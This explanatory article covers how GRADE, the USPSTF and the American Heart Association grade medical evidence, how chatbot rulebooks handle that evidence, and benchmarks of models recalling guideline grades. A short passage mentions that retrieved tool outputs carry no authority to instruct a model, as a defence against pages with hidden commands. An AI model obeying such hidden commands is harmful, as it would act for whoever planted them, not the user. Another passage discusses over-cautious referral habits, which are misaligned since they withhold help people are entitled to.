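# Writing medical evidence standards into the rules that govern health chatbots

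## How medicine grades evidence and recommendations

A health chatbot is a computer program, now usually a large language model, that answers questions about symptoms, tests and treatments in ordinary conversation. Some companies build chatbots only for this purpose, but many people ask a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyzed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that volunteers in the United States shared between July 2025 and June 2026. It found that health and medicine was the most common main subject, accounting for one conversation in ten.

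Chatbots can state a settled finding and a tentative one in the same tone. Researchers are surer that "babies who sleep on their fronts are more likely to die suddenly" than that "testosterone makes prostate cancer spread", but a reader can't tell this from the wording.

Guideline bodies (organisations that issue clinical recommendations, such as specialist societies, national institutes and government task forces) commonly attach two judgments to their advice. The certainty of evidence is how confident one can be that the true effect of a treatment is close to the estimate. The strength of recommendation is how firmly the panel advises for or against a course of action. The two match less often than a newcomer would expect, and a chatbot that treats them as the same can mislead people even when every fact it cites is correct.

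The most widely used method for making both judgments is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). An informal group began work on it in 2000, partly because the many rival grading systems confused readers. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations from over 20 countries now endorse or use it. Between April and June 2025, the *BMJ* published Core GRADE, a seven-part restatement of the essentials. Guyatt (2025) explained in *Why Core GRADE is needed* that twenty years of separate papers had left users with outdated, badly organised guidance.

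### Rating the evidence

A GRADE rating begins with a question that specifies a population, an intervention, a comparison and the outcomes, a structure abbreviated as PICO (Guyatt, 2025, *Core GRADE 1*). The panel decides which outcomes are critical to the decision. It then looks for the best estimate of the intervention's effect on each one, ideally from a systematic review, which searches for all the relevant research and pools the results.

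Panels want that estimate in absolute terms. A treatment that halves a risk may lower it from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use these two cases in *Core GRADE 2* to show why a patient learns so little from the relative figure.

Each outcome gets its own certainty rating. Evidence from randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, starts at high certainty. Observational studies compare people whose treatment was decided in ordinary life or care. Their evidence starts at low certainty because of residual confounding, which means the treated and untreated groups may differ in ways that no statistical adjustment removes.

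From the starting level the panel can go down one or two steps for each of five reasons.

*Risk of bias* means flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies, such as letting participants know which treatment they were getting. The rating depends on how much of the pooled result comes from flawed studies. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, suggest rating the evidence down when flawed studies carry more than a threshold of 55% to 65% of the statistical weight. If the sound studies carry enough weight and disagree with the flawed ones, reviewers should use the sound ones alone. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1 day in three trials at low risk of bias and by 4.4 days in six trials at high risk. The reviewers used the 1-day figure and did not rate the evidence down.

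*Imprecision* means that the confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies, is so wide that a sensible person might decide differently at its two ends. *Inconsistency* means that the studies have conflicting results. *Indirectness* means that the research doesn't closely match the question. The studies may have involved different patients, taken place in a specialised hospital when the reader has an ordinary one, or measured a surrogate outcome, such as a laboratory value, instead of something a patient would notice.

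*Publication bias* is difficult to judge because the panel has to guess at studies it cannot see, but it has reason to suspect they exist. Guyatt and colleagues cite an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 negative or questionable trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published as though they were positive.

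Ratings can also rise, mostly for observational evidence. A large effect can raise a rating because hidden differences between groups are unlikely to explain it. Core GRADE sets the threshold at a relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 for one level, and above 5 or below 0.2 for two. Sleeping on the front multiplies a baby's odds of sudden infant death by about 4.5, so the rating for that evidence rises one level. A dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment brings more of the effect, can also raise a rating, but it can be misleading. Several studies once found that pancreatic cancer rose with coffee drinking, but smokers drank more coffee, and smoking was the cause.

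Standard GRADE also allows rating up when any remaining confounding would have made the effect look smaller than it is. Core GRADE omits this ground, although the GRADE Working Group still requires panels to consider it before they can say they used GRADE. The difference will seldom change a rating, but it means "rated with GRADE" can describe slightly different procedures.

GRADE rates the certainty of evidence at one of four levels, which BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains by how close the true effect is likely to be to the estimate. High certainty means great confidence that the true effect is similar to the estimate, and moderate certainty means that it is probably close. At low certainty the true effect might be markedly different, and at very low certainty it probably is. When a panel needs a single rating for the whole body of evidence, it usually uses the lowest rating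 among the critical outcomes.

Grading requires judgment, and BMJ Best Practice acknowledges that two people looking at the same studies might reasonably arrive at different levels. The method records where they disagreed.

### A worked example

Suppose a panel asks whether adults who have had a kidney stone should take a daily tablet or no tablet. (The tablet and its numbers are invented.) The panel treats two outcomes as critical: another stone within two years, and a drop in blood potassium large enough to need treatment.

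Without the tablet, 200 people in 1,000 get another stone. The pooled randomised trials give a relative risk of 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.96. The panel applies those figures to the baseline:

- best estimate: 200 × (1 − 0.80) = 40 fewer people with a stone per 1,000
- favourable end of the interval: 200 × (1 − 0.67) = 66 fewer
- unfavourable end: 200 × (1 − 0.96) = 8 fewer

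To judge imprecision, the panel needs a threshold. Guyatt and colleagues recommend the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients perceive as important. Suppose the panel sets it at 20 fewer stones per 1,000. The best estimate is 40 fewer, so the panel rates its certainty that the tablet prevents an important number of stones. Because the interval includes reductions as small as 8, the panel lowers the rating one level, from high to moderate.

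The panel then looks at how the researchers ran the trials. In the trials carrying 70% of the weight, the researchers told participants what they were taking and counted stones by asking them. People who knew they were on the tablet may have blamed a twinge on something other than a stone, which would make the tablet look more effective than it is. The panel therefore lowers the rating another level, to low. It finds no problems under the other three headings, so the rating for stones stays at low.

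For potassium, the trials show 55 more people per 1,000 needing treatment, with an interval from 26 more to 84 more. The panel again takes 20 per 1,000 as the smallest important difference, and this time the whole interval is above it. A laboratory measured the potassium, so knowing who received which treatment would hardly affect the results, and the rating stays at high. The same trials give low certainty about the benefit but high certainty about the harm, and the overall rating is low.

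The choice of threshold can change a certainty rating. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia that Guyatt and colleagues discuss, the drugs led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. A panel that regards 10 deaths per 1,000 as the smallest important difference has to rate down the certainty of this evidence, while a panel that sets the figure at 5 does not. Both panels have the same data, so the rating depends partly on a value judgment about how many lives make a difference important.

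A confidence interval can also be wide enough to lower the rating by two levels at once. For lower doses of corticosteroids in vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, the estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Because that range includes both an important benefit and an important harm, imprecision alone reduces the rating to low.

### From certainty to a recommendation

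People who write systematic reviews stop at the ratings. A guideline panel has to go on and say what to do.

Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, divides the factors a guideline panel weighs into primary and secondary. The primary factors are the balance of benefits, harms and burdens; the certainty of the evidence; and what patients value. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary, and matter most when the panel is deciding for a population rather than for one patient. Another GRADE paper, *A guide for health professionals to interpret and use recommendations in guidelines* (2016), counts resources among the four main factors. If the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, the panel makes a strong recommendation. If the balance is less clear, it makes a conditional recommendation, which many guidelines call weak. Either kind of recommendation can be for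 or against an intervention.

The kidney stone tablet would get a conditional recommendation at best, because its benefit is uncertain, its harm is known, and people will weigh the two differently. Someone who has passed three stones would probably take it, while someone who had a single stone years ago and dislikes blood tests might well refuse.

Even when the evidence is high quality, a panel may make only a weak recommendation. The *GRADE Handbook* (2013), edited by Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, gives the example of lung cancer that surgeons cannot remove. Good trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends life by a few months on average, but chemotherapy also brings harm and burden, and patients disagree about whether the extra months are worth it. The handbook describes such cases as common and calls the separation of evidence quality from recommendation strength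 the defining feature of GRADE.

A strong recommendation means that nearly all patients in the same position would want the recommended course if they knew the facts. A conditional recommendation means that most would want it but a considerable number would not. Clinicians can act on a strong recommendation for most patients without discussing the alternatives at length. A conditional recommendation calls for shared decision-making, in which the clinician and patient choose care based on both the evidence and the patient's values. BMJ Best Practice describes this process as essential in such cases. Policymakers can generally adopt a strong recommendation as policy, but a conditional one needs substantial debate with the people it would affect.

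A chatbot can fairly summarize a strong recommendation as "Doctors recommend the tablet," but using the same summary for a conditional recommendation leaves out the panel's main point, which is that the answer depends on the person asking.

### When a strong recommendation rests on low certainty

Panels using GRADE should normally make strong recommendations only on evidence of high or moderate certainty. *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for the guideline-writing software MAGICapp, lists the five exceptions in a table that Guyatt supplied. In all five, the panel would feel little regret if later research proved it wrong.

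The clearest exception is life-threatening illness. Avian influenza kills a large share of the people who catch it, and the only evidence that the antiviral oseltamivir helps was indirect, from seasonal influenza. The World Health Organization strongly recommended the drug anyway, because there was no effective alternative and the adverse effects were tolerable.

A panel may also advise strongly against a treatment with doubtful benefit and well-established harm, as an international guideline did with azathioprine plus corticosteroids for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. It may also strongly recommend one of two options that seem about equally good, on weak evidence, if that option is clearly safer or cheaper. For example, one type of stomach lymphoma appears to respond as well to antibiotics against the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* as to radiotherapy or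 removal of the stomach, and few people would want to try surgery first.

In the two remaining situations, the harm is uncertain. Panels are confident that different anticoagulants work about equally well in pregnancy, but weak evidence suggests that some of the newer tablets could hurt the unborn child. That is reason enough to avoid them when other drugs work as well. In the last situation, the possible harm is catastrophic. Testosterone probably improves quality of life for men who lack it, but low-certainty evidence suggests that it helps an existing prostate cancer to spread, and the US Endocrine Society recommended against giving it to men with that cancer. The tentative claim about testosterone therefore supports firm advice, and a chatbot should be able to give that advice firmly while still saying that the evidence behind it is thin.

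Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, checked how often guidelines from two large American sources kept to the exceptions. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, which write heart guidelines jointly, had made 232 strong recommendations on low-quality evidence, and only 26 fitted one of the five situations. The American Society of Clinical Oncology had made 122, of which 40 fitted. Recommendations labelled as based on expert consensus were less likely to fit than the others. Neither source uses GRADE, so the study judged them by a standard they had not adopted. Still, the justification for the exceptions does not depend on which scheme a panel follows, and most of these recommendations lacked it.

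Guidelines that do use GRADE perform better. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, a study of 202 recommendations in eight national guidelines, found that 64% of the strong ones were based on low or very low certainty evidence. Most of those could be matched to one of the five situations, but none of the guideline documents included this information. A model that reads "strong recommendation, low certainty" in such a document will not find which exception, if any, applies.

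### Letters, classes and levels

GRADE is not the only scheme that a chatbot will meet. Two others turn up constantly in American medicine.

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) grades preventive services such as screening tests. It bases each grade on the estimated net benefit, meaning benefits minus harms, and its certainty about that estimate. An A requires high certainty of a substantial net benefit. A B requires high certainty of a moderate net benefit, or moderate certainty of a moderate to substantial one. A C means at least moderate certainty that the net benefit is small, so clinicians should offer the service selectively. The task force gives a D to advise against a service that has no net benefit or does more harm than good. If certainty is low, it issues an I statement, for insufficient evidence, which recommends neither for nor against the service, however large the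 benefit appears.

The American Heart Association gives each recommendation a class for its strength and a level for its evidence. The May 2019 version of its table, *Applying Class of Recommendation and Level of Evidence to Clinical Strategies*, defines Class 1 as strong, with benefit greatly outweighing risk, and Class 2a as moderate, with benefit most likely outweighing risk. The lower classes are 2b, for treatments that clinicians may consider, and 3, for those they should not use. Evidence levels run from A, which rests on multiple randomised trials or pooled analyses of them, down to C. Suffixes mark the kind of evidence: R for randomised, NR for nonrandomised, LD for limited data and EO for expert opinion.

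| Who grades | Evidence | Recommendation | When evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE Working Group | High, moderate, low or very low, for each outcome | Strong or conditional, for or against | Usually conditional; strong in five situations |
| USPSTF | High, moderate or low certainty of net benefit | A, B, C or D | I statement, with no recommendation |
| American Heart Association | A, B-R, B-NR, C-LD or C-EO | Class 1, 2a, 2b or 3 | Class 1 remains possible |

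A chart for converting between USPSTF and GRADE ratings would not work, because a USPSTF letter combines the size of the benefit with the certainty about it, and nobody can recover the certainty from a B alone. A conditional recommendation under GRADE might correspond to a C if the benefit is certain but small, but if the evidence is poor, the task force would have issued an I statement and made no recommendation. USPSTF also notes that it has three levels of certainty where GRADE has four.

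The American Heart Association's Class 2a has no equivalent in GRADE, which has only two strengths of recommendation. The association's levels of evidence also depend more on study design than GRADE's do, so the kidney stone trials, which were rated down to low under GRADE, might well be rated B-R. The association states in its table that there may be "a very clear clinical consensus" for a therapy even though no randomised trials exist. Class 1 recommendations at level C are therefore ordinary in its scheme, whereas a GRADE panel would have to justify a strong recommendation based on similar evidence.

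The schemes also differ in scope. The task force does not consider cost, while GRADE panels may. The task force's grades apply only to people in the United States who have no signs or symptoms of the condition in question. A C grade for a screening test therefore does not apply to someone who has already found a lump, and a chatbot that quotes it to them makes a serious mistake even if the citation is accurate. It is safer to keep each grade in its own scheme, name the body that issued it and the population it covers, and explain it in words.

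### What a behavioral rule is

A behavioral rule is any written instruction meant to shape a chatbot's answers. There are three places to put one.

A developer's training principles are documents that describe how its models should behave, and the developer uses them in training. Several companies publish theirs. A principle has to be general because it can affect every product built on the model. It can require the model to match the firmness of its advice to the strength of the recommendation, but it cannot sensibly list the current grade of every screening test.

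The system prompt is text that a developer, or a company using the developer's model, places before the user's conversation. It applies only to that product, and its owner can rewrite it in minutes when a guideline changes. A hospital could use it to name the guideline bodies its chatbot should follow.

A scoring rubric is a list of criteria that a person or another model uses to mark sample answers. If the developer trains on those marks, the model learns to produce answers that score well. The result then depends heavily on whether the marker knows the correct grade for the evidence or recommendation. An answer that turns a conditional recommendation into "you should" can still be fluent and name a real guideline, so a rubric that rewards only accuracy and clarity may give it full marks.

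## What the published rules of chatbots say about medical evidence

Two companies have published their training principles at length. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec. The first version came out in May 2024 and the eighth on 29 October 2026, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published what it calls a constitution in January 2026. Microsoft AI has a 37-page draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which is mainly about keeping people in control of very capable AI. Microsoft intends it to guide models from 2027, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

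OpenAI explained its latest revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, arguing that more capable models need to understand what people intend and value so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The company regrouped its rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

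OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who can override it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025) has five levels, and the new version keeps them. Nobody can override a root rule, and only OpenAI can change a system rule. A company that builds on the model can explicitly override a developer-level default, and the person chatting can explicitly override a user-level one. Context can override a guideline, the lowest level, even without an explicit instruction. OpenAI prefers to put as many rules as possible at this level, to avoid being paternalistic.

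These documents are not reliable descriptions of what chatbots do. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The company also warned in 2025 that the public version may leave out details, so a medical rule missing from the published text could still exist in an internal one.

### Confidence and uncertainty

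OpenAI's first Model Spec ranked the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By 2025, OpenAI was telling the model to express uncertainty whenever this would or should change the person's behavior, and to take particular care when the stakes are high. This was only a guideline, so a product designed for brisk, short replies might weaken it unintentionally. The 2026 version keeps the duty at least in general terms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty in that version includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about.

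Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, which means expressing a belief with neither more nor less confidence than Claude has in it. This rules out both overselling, which is presenting a conditional or poorly supported recommendation as firm, and equivocation, which is hedging or sending the person elsewhere when a firm recommendation exists.

However, both companies write mainly about the model's own uncertainty, while a GRADE rating describes the certainty of the evidence. A model can be certain that a panel rated the evidence for a drug as low. Answering "I'm not certain whether this works" would then imply that a better-informed source could settle the matter, when nobody has done the trials. "Researchers don't yet know whether this works" would be accurate.

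OpenAI's old ranking also fits poorly with conditional recommendations. It rates right answers higher the more confident they are, but when a recommendation is conditional, a more confident "yes" is less accurate.

### Disputed questions and official bodies

Two of OpenAI's rules deal with pressure on the content of an answer. Under the objectivity rule, the model was supposed to describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly and give more weight to the better-supported ones. Under the rule against sycophancy, or flattery, it was not supposed to change its answer to please the person. Both rules predate October 2025, since they were in the February 2025 version that Mowshowitz reviewed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

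Newsroom America lists objectivity among the stronger defaults that OpenAI kept when it dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. Users and developers can still ask the model to argue one side, but the model should not do so just because it thinks they would like to hear it. So a man who plainly hopes that diet will let him avoid statins should get the same account of the evidence as a man who is eager to start them.

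Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people will dislike the answer. Anthropic also says that Claude's confidence in a claim should follow the evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is in tension with the position of an official scientific or government body.

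Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app say that Gemini should avoid producing harmful medical information that conflicts with scientific or medical consensus or with evidence-based practice. This wording makes consensus the reference point, whereas Anthropic's uses the evidence and treats the official position as one more thing for the model to consider.

Google's version is easier to check, since a reviewer can look up what the major bodies recommend, but it gives no guidance for when those bodies disagree. Anthropic's version would let Claude keep giving sound advice if a health agency abandoned it for political reasons. It also creates a risk that a model will favor its own impression of a few studies over the conclusions of a panel that searched for all of them and rated the evidence for each outcome. Anthropic leaves the model to decide how much weight to give a careful panel.

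### How much help to give

The October 2025 Model Spec had a rule for "regulated advice", which is advice in fields such as medicine and law, where practitioners usually need a licence. OpenAI wanted the model to give people the information they needed to understand their situation and, where appropriate, to discuss possible courses of action. The model could add a short disclaimer and suggest seeing a professional, but it was not supposed to give definitive professional advice. A developer could override this default by confirming that its product complied with the law.

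It is less clear how much of this rule survives. 日本時事新聞, which compared the August and October 2026 versions, mentions no change to it, and neither does Newsroom America in its summary of OpenAI's announcement. A broader promise about OpenAI's own products certainly remains, as one of the "red-line principles" that Mowshowitz found unchanged: "People should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information from our models."

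Some of the additions apply to medicine without mentioning it. OpenAI says the model should follow the professional norms of the setting it is working in. Where those norms allow several reasonable approaches and the person would probably want to compare them, the model should briefly explain the important trade-offs. This is close to what a conditional recommendation requires, and a doctor would recognise it as the beginning of shared decision-making. OpenAI also tells the model not to turn a request for help into a lecture. If the model thinks someone is making a mistake, it may raise facts or consequences they have overlooked, but it must not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as their actual decision.

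Anthropic asks for more directness. It wants Claude's advice to be frank, tailored to the person's situation and based on care for them rather than defensive caution, and it counts needless caveats as a failure. For a strong recommendation, this is plainly the better instruction. A parent who asks how to put a newborn down to sleep should be told "on the back", without added advice to consult a pediatrician. Frankness is riskier with a conditional recommendation, because a model told to be direct may make the person's choice for them.

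### Usage policies and the rumor of October 2025

OpenAI revised its usage policy on 29 October 2025, two days after the date on that year's Model Spec. The new policy prohibited using the company's services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Within days, posts on social media claimed that ChatGPT had stopped giving medical advice. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health, replied that this was untrue, that the restriction was not new and that the model would behave as before. An earlier policy had contained a similar restriction.

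The confusion came from treating usage policies and rules of model behavior as the same thing. A usage policy is part of a company's agreement with its customers and limits what they may do with the service, while a rule of model behavior describes how the model should answer. The Model Spec separates the two, describing the usage policies as the company's expectations for how people should use ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface. A clinic that sold ChatGPT's treatment plans to patients with no clinician involved would break the policy. Someone who asks ChatGPT what a blood test result means is using it as OpenAI intended, and the policy doesn't tell the model how to reply.

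Anthropic's usage policy requires businesses that use Claude to give the public medical guidance to have a qualified professional review the content before it goes out, and to disclose that AI helped produce it. The policy exempts advice about sleep, exercise and other matters of general wellness.

The terms for dedicated health products are cautious too. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space where people can connect their medical records. OpenAI said the product was meant to support medical care, not replace it, and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The hospital version, ChatGPT for Healthcare, followed the same week. Hospitals could connect their own policies and care pathways, which let them choose which guidance their staff would see. It also came with citations giving the title, journal and date of each source, but a doctor can't tell from these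 details whether a guideline panel's recommendation was strong or conditional.

### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

The phrase about diagnosis and treatment has a legal purpose. In the United States, software can count as a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then regulates it. The agency infers the maker's intention partly from its labels, advertising and public statements. General health information usually falls outside the definition, and the FDA doesn't actively regulate low-risk products for general wellness.

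A 2016 law also exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA explained the exemption in guidance it revised in January 2026. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline, and offer recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, rather than rely mainly on the software.

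A chatbot that recommends treatments directly to patients can't use this exemption, since a patient is not a health professional. Its maker has to argue that the product only informs people, and that argument weakens as the chatbot's answers become more specific and its advertising claims become more ambitious. The company's lawyers may therefore want vaguer answers than would be medically appropriate, even where a strong recommendation exists.

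For clinicians' tools, by contrast, the law encourages answers that name the guideline, the strength of the recommendation and the certainty of the evidence, because these details make it much easier for a doctor to review the basis for the answer. In its 2026 revision, the FDA also said that it would generally not enforce device requirements against otherwise exempt software for offering a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. Earlier guidance had favoured software that offered a list of options.

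### The disappearing disclaimer

For years the standard precaution was a disclaimer that the chatbot was not a doctor. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, measured how often models still included one. They gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin), then searched the outputs for disclaimers.

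The share of language model outputs with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For models that interpret images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. By 2025, most of the models gave no disclaimers. The researchers want disclaimers restored and adapted to the context of each answer, because the models still make mistakes and now sound more authoritative when they do.

The researchers' count doesn't explain why disclaimers became less common. Developers may have trained models to drop them because users found them tiresome, or they may have become rarer as models grew more willing to answer. A fixed disclaimer would be a poor substitute for a grade of the evidence, because it gives "put your baby to sleep on its back" the same warning as a guess about a supplement, so readers can't tell which answers to doubt. The adapted disclaimers that the researchers propose would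 be more useful if they varied with the strength of the evidence.

### One question under all of these rules

Suppose a woman who had a single kidney stone four years ago asks a chatbot whether she should take the daily tablet from the worked example. The panel in that example recommended it conditionally, unsure of the benefit (40 fewer people with a stone per 1,000) but sure of the harm (55 more per 1,000 needing treatment for low potassium). Suppose also that a society of kidney specialists looked at the same trials and strongly recommended the tablet.

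Under the published rules, the chatbot should engage with a user's question. It mustn't invent figures, and it mustn't slant its answer because she has said she hates taking pills. It can suggest that she talk to her doctor, but that can't be its whole answer.

A chatbot might reply, "Doctors recommend the tablet for people who have had a kidney stone. It cuts the risk of another by about a fifth, but ask your doctor to keep an eye on your potassium." The recommendation exists, and the figure is the trials' best estimate. The reply doesn't flatter her or prescribe the tablet, and it agrees with two guideline bodies. It would probably satisfy OpenAI's rules on objectivity and regulated advice, and Google's on medical consensus.

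The answer is still bad because it presents one panel's conditional recommendation as firm and omits the other body's disagreement about strength. It gives the benefit as a relative figure, which sounds larger than 40 in 1,000, and gives no figure for the harm, which is more common and better established than the benefit. Anthropic's calibration requirement comes closest to ruling out such an answer, but it would do so only if the model had the grade and applied calibration to the firmness of its advice as well as to its factual claims.

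None of the rules described here names GRADE or any other grading system, ranks guideline bodies, or explains what to do when those bodies disagree. Google's reference to evidence-based practice is the closest to a named standard, and both recommendations in the example would meet it.

### General principles or specific medical rules

Developers could fill these gaps with detailed medical instructions. OpenAI's general argument for writing default rules, given in the 2025 Model Spec, is that working out the right behavior from higher principles on the fly is impractical and makes a model less predictable. A written default also gives the model a template for similar conflicts. Specific rules are easier to audit as well. Testers can check whether an answer names the issuing body and the strength of its recommendation, but they may disagree about whether it showed care. Physicians have already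 written criteria at this level of detail for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers.

Examples can serve some of the same purpose if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples in the 2026 Spec, several considerations already point to the same answer, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The kidney stone question would be a better example because frankness and respect for the person's choice favor different answers.

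Anthropic argues for principles over rules. It accepts that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but says they fail in situations their writers did not foresee. It also worries about what a model learns from following a rule that doesn't serve the person. If Claude always had to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even where this did no good, it might generalise and come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping. A rule that ended every health answer with "see your doctor" could have the same effect.

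Detailed rules also pose a practical problem in medicine. Panels revise their recommendations, but a model keeps the grade it learned in training until the developer retrains it. Screening programs also differ by country, so an instruction to follow the USPSTF would suit a user in Ohio but could mislead one in Norway.

These objections count against writing the grades themselves into the training principles, but much less against writing in the method for using them. A rule such as "Advise as firmly as the issuing body does, and say how good the evidence is" will not go out of date when a panel changes its mind, and it applies as well in Oslo as in Columbus. The system prompt can name the preferred guideline bodies, and the chatbot can look up the current grades in the guidelines when someone asks.

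Under OpenAI's rules, a guideline that the model looks up is a tool output, and tool outputs have no authority to issue instructions unless a higher-level instruction delegates it. This is a sensible defence against web pages with hidden commands in them. But it also means that a retrieved sentence such as "clinicians should offer the test" is something the model can use as information but doesn't have to follow. A hospital that wants its chatbot to follow a particular guideline therefore has to say so in the system prompt.

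## Getting the right recommendation and grade to the model

A hospital can tell its chatbot to follow a particular guideline and be only as firm as the panel was. That instruction won't help the woman with the kidney stone unless the model has the panel's grade for the tablet.

The model can get a recommendation's grade from its training, from a web search, or from a store of graded recommendations that the chatbot's owner maintains. With a store, the software passes the model the right recommendation along with its grade. Searching the web and using a store are both forms of retrieval, which means giving the model passages to read before it answers.

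### What models remember

Models can reproduce much of what guidelines recommend, but they are bad at naming the guideline a recommendation came from. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and had a language model write a medical conversation around each one. They gave eight models, released between April 2024 and August 2025, two tasks. In the first, the model read the whole conversation and had to identify the recommendation and name the guideline. In the second, the researchers cut the conversation off just before the clinician applied the recommendation, and the model had to write the next reply.

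The models recognised between 71.1% and 89.6% of the recommendations but gave the correct guideline title in only 3.6% to 29.7% of cases. Their own replies followed the recommendation 21.8% to 63.2% of the time. GPT-5 did best on both titles and replies. Another model did the scoring, and its judgments agreed substantially with clinicians', but it could be lenient. It credited GPT-4o with recommending tebentafusp, a drug for melanoma of the eye, when GPT-4o had only mentioned that immunotherapy might be an option.

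The poor result on titles matters because a grade belongs to one recommendation by one body. A model may have learned that people who have had a kidney stone are often offered the tablet. If it can't identify who recommended the tablet, it can't give the strength of the recommendation, and the reader has nothing to look up. Most of the models did slightly worse on titles in the 6,632 cases where a mistake could quickly cause death or severe harm. GPT-5 gave the right title in 27.7% of those cases.

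*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) tested GPT-5 on evidence grades as well as answers. GPT-4o turned each of 8,533 abstracts from Cochrane, an organisation known for its systematic reviews of health care, into a clinical question, an answer (yes, no or not enough evidence) and a label for the quality of the evidence. GPT-5 then had to supply the answer and the label from memory. It got 67.8% of the answers right but only 38.8% of the quality labels, which had five options (the four GRADE levels and "missing").

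GPT-5 did worst on questions where the evidence was insufficient. It recognised only 37% of them, and when it answered "no evidence", it was wrong 70% of the time. Some of these errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, since a manual check of 100 questions found 86 fully consistent with the abstract, but that problem is too small to explain a score of 38.8%.

When GPT-5 answered from memory, its accuracy also rose with the number of citations a review had, from 59.1% for the least cited reviews to 79.1% for the most cited. People with unusual conditions, who have fewer other places to look, would therefore get less reliable answers.

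The same benchmark included 2,581 recommendations from the American Heart Association. Even GPT-4o-mini, a small model, correctly judged whether evidence supported the recommendation 94.0% of the time. Asked to score the evidence from 1 to 5, it gave just over 4 to recommendations based on several randomised trials and between 3.6 and 3.8 to those based on limited data or expert opinion. This tested reading more than memory, because the model was given the recommendation and the association's wording offers clues to the class. For example, one recommendation in the benchmark describes a heart scan as "reasonable", and its class is 2a. With the text supplied, GPT-4o-mini could put the recommendations in roughly the right order, but its scores for evidence from several trials and for expert opinion differed by only about half a point.

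### Is the grade hidden inside the model?

A model might encode the strength of evidence internally even if its answers can't convey it. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tests for this signal in 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect internally. The models range from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

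The study used 20,611 short clinical claims, each with one of four evidence grades. Tayebi Arasteh recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it processed each claim, and trained a simple classifier to predict the grade from them. The model also had to state the grade in words.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the classifier separates one grade from the others. For "low", it is the chance that the classifier gives a random claim graded "low" a higher score for "low" than a random claim with another grade. Random guessing would get 50% and a perfect classifier 100%. The median AUROC across the 22 models, averaged over the four grades, was 71.8%.

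When asked directly for the grade, the models did much worse. The median model gave the right grade for 22.2% of claims with no examples in the prompt and 21.8% with eight worked examples. Random guessing among the four grades would get 25%. These figures exclude models that gave no usable answers (six of the 22 when the prompt had no examples).

The study's checks suggest that the signal in the activations is shallow, so it doesn't establish that the models can identify the grade but fail to report it. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim, with no language model involved, reached 78.9%. When the activation classifier was trained on two grading schemes and tested on a third, it fell to 52.0%, about the same as chance. It also performed best on the smallest model's activations. The classifier had mostly learned which vocabulary goes with which grade in this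 collection, so a developer couldn't rely on it to recover the grade of an unfamiliar recommendation.

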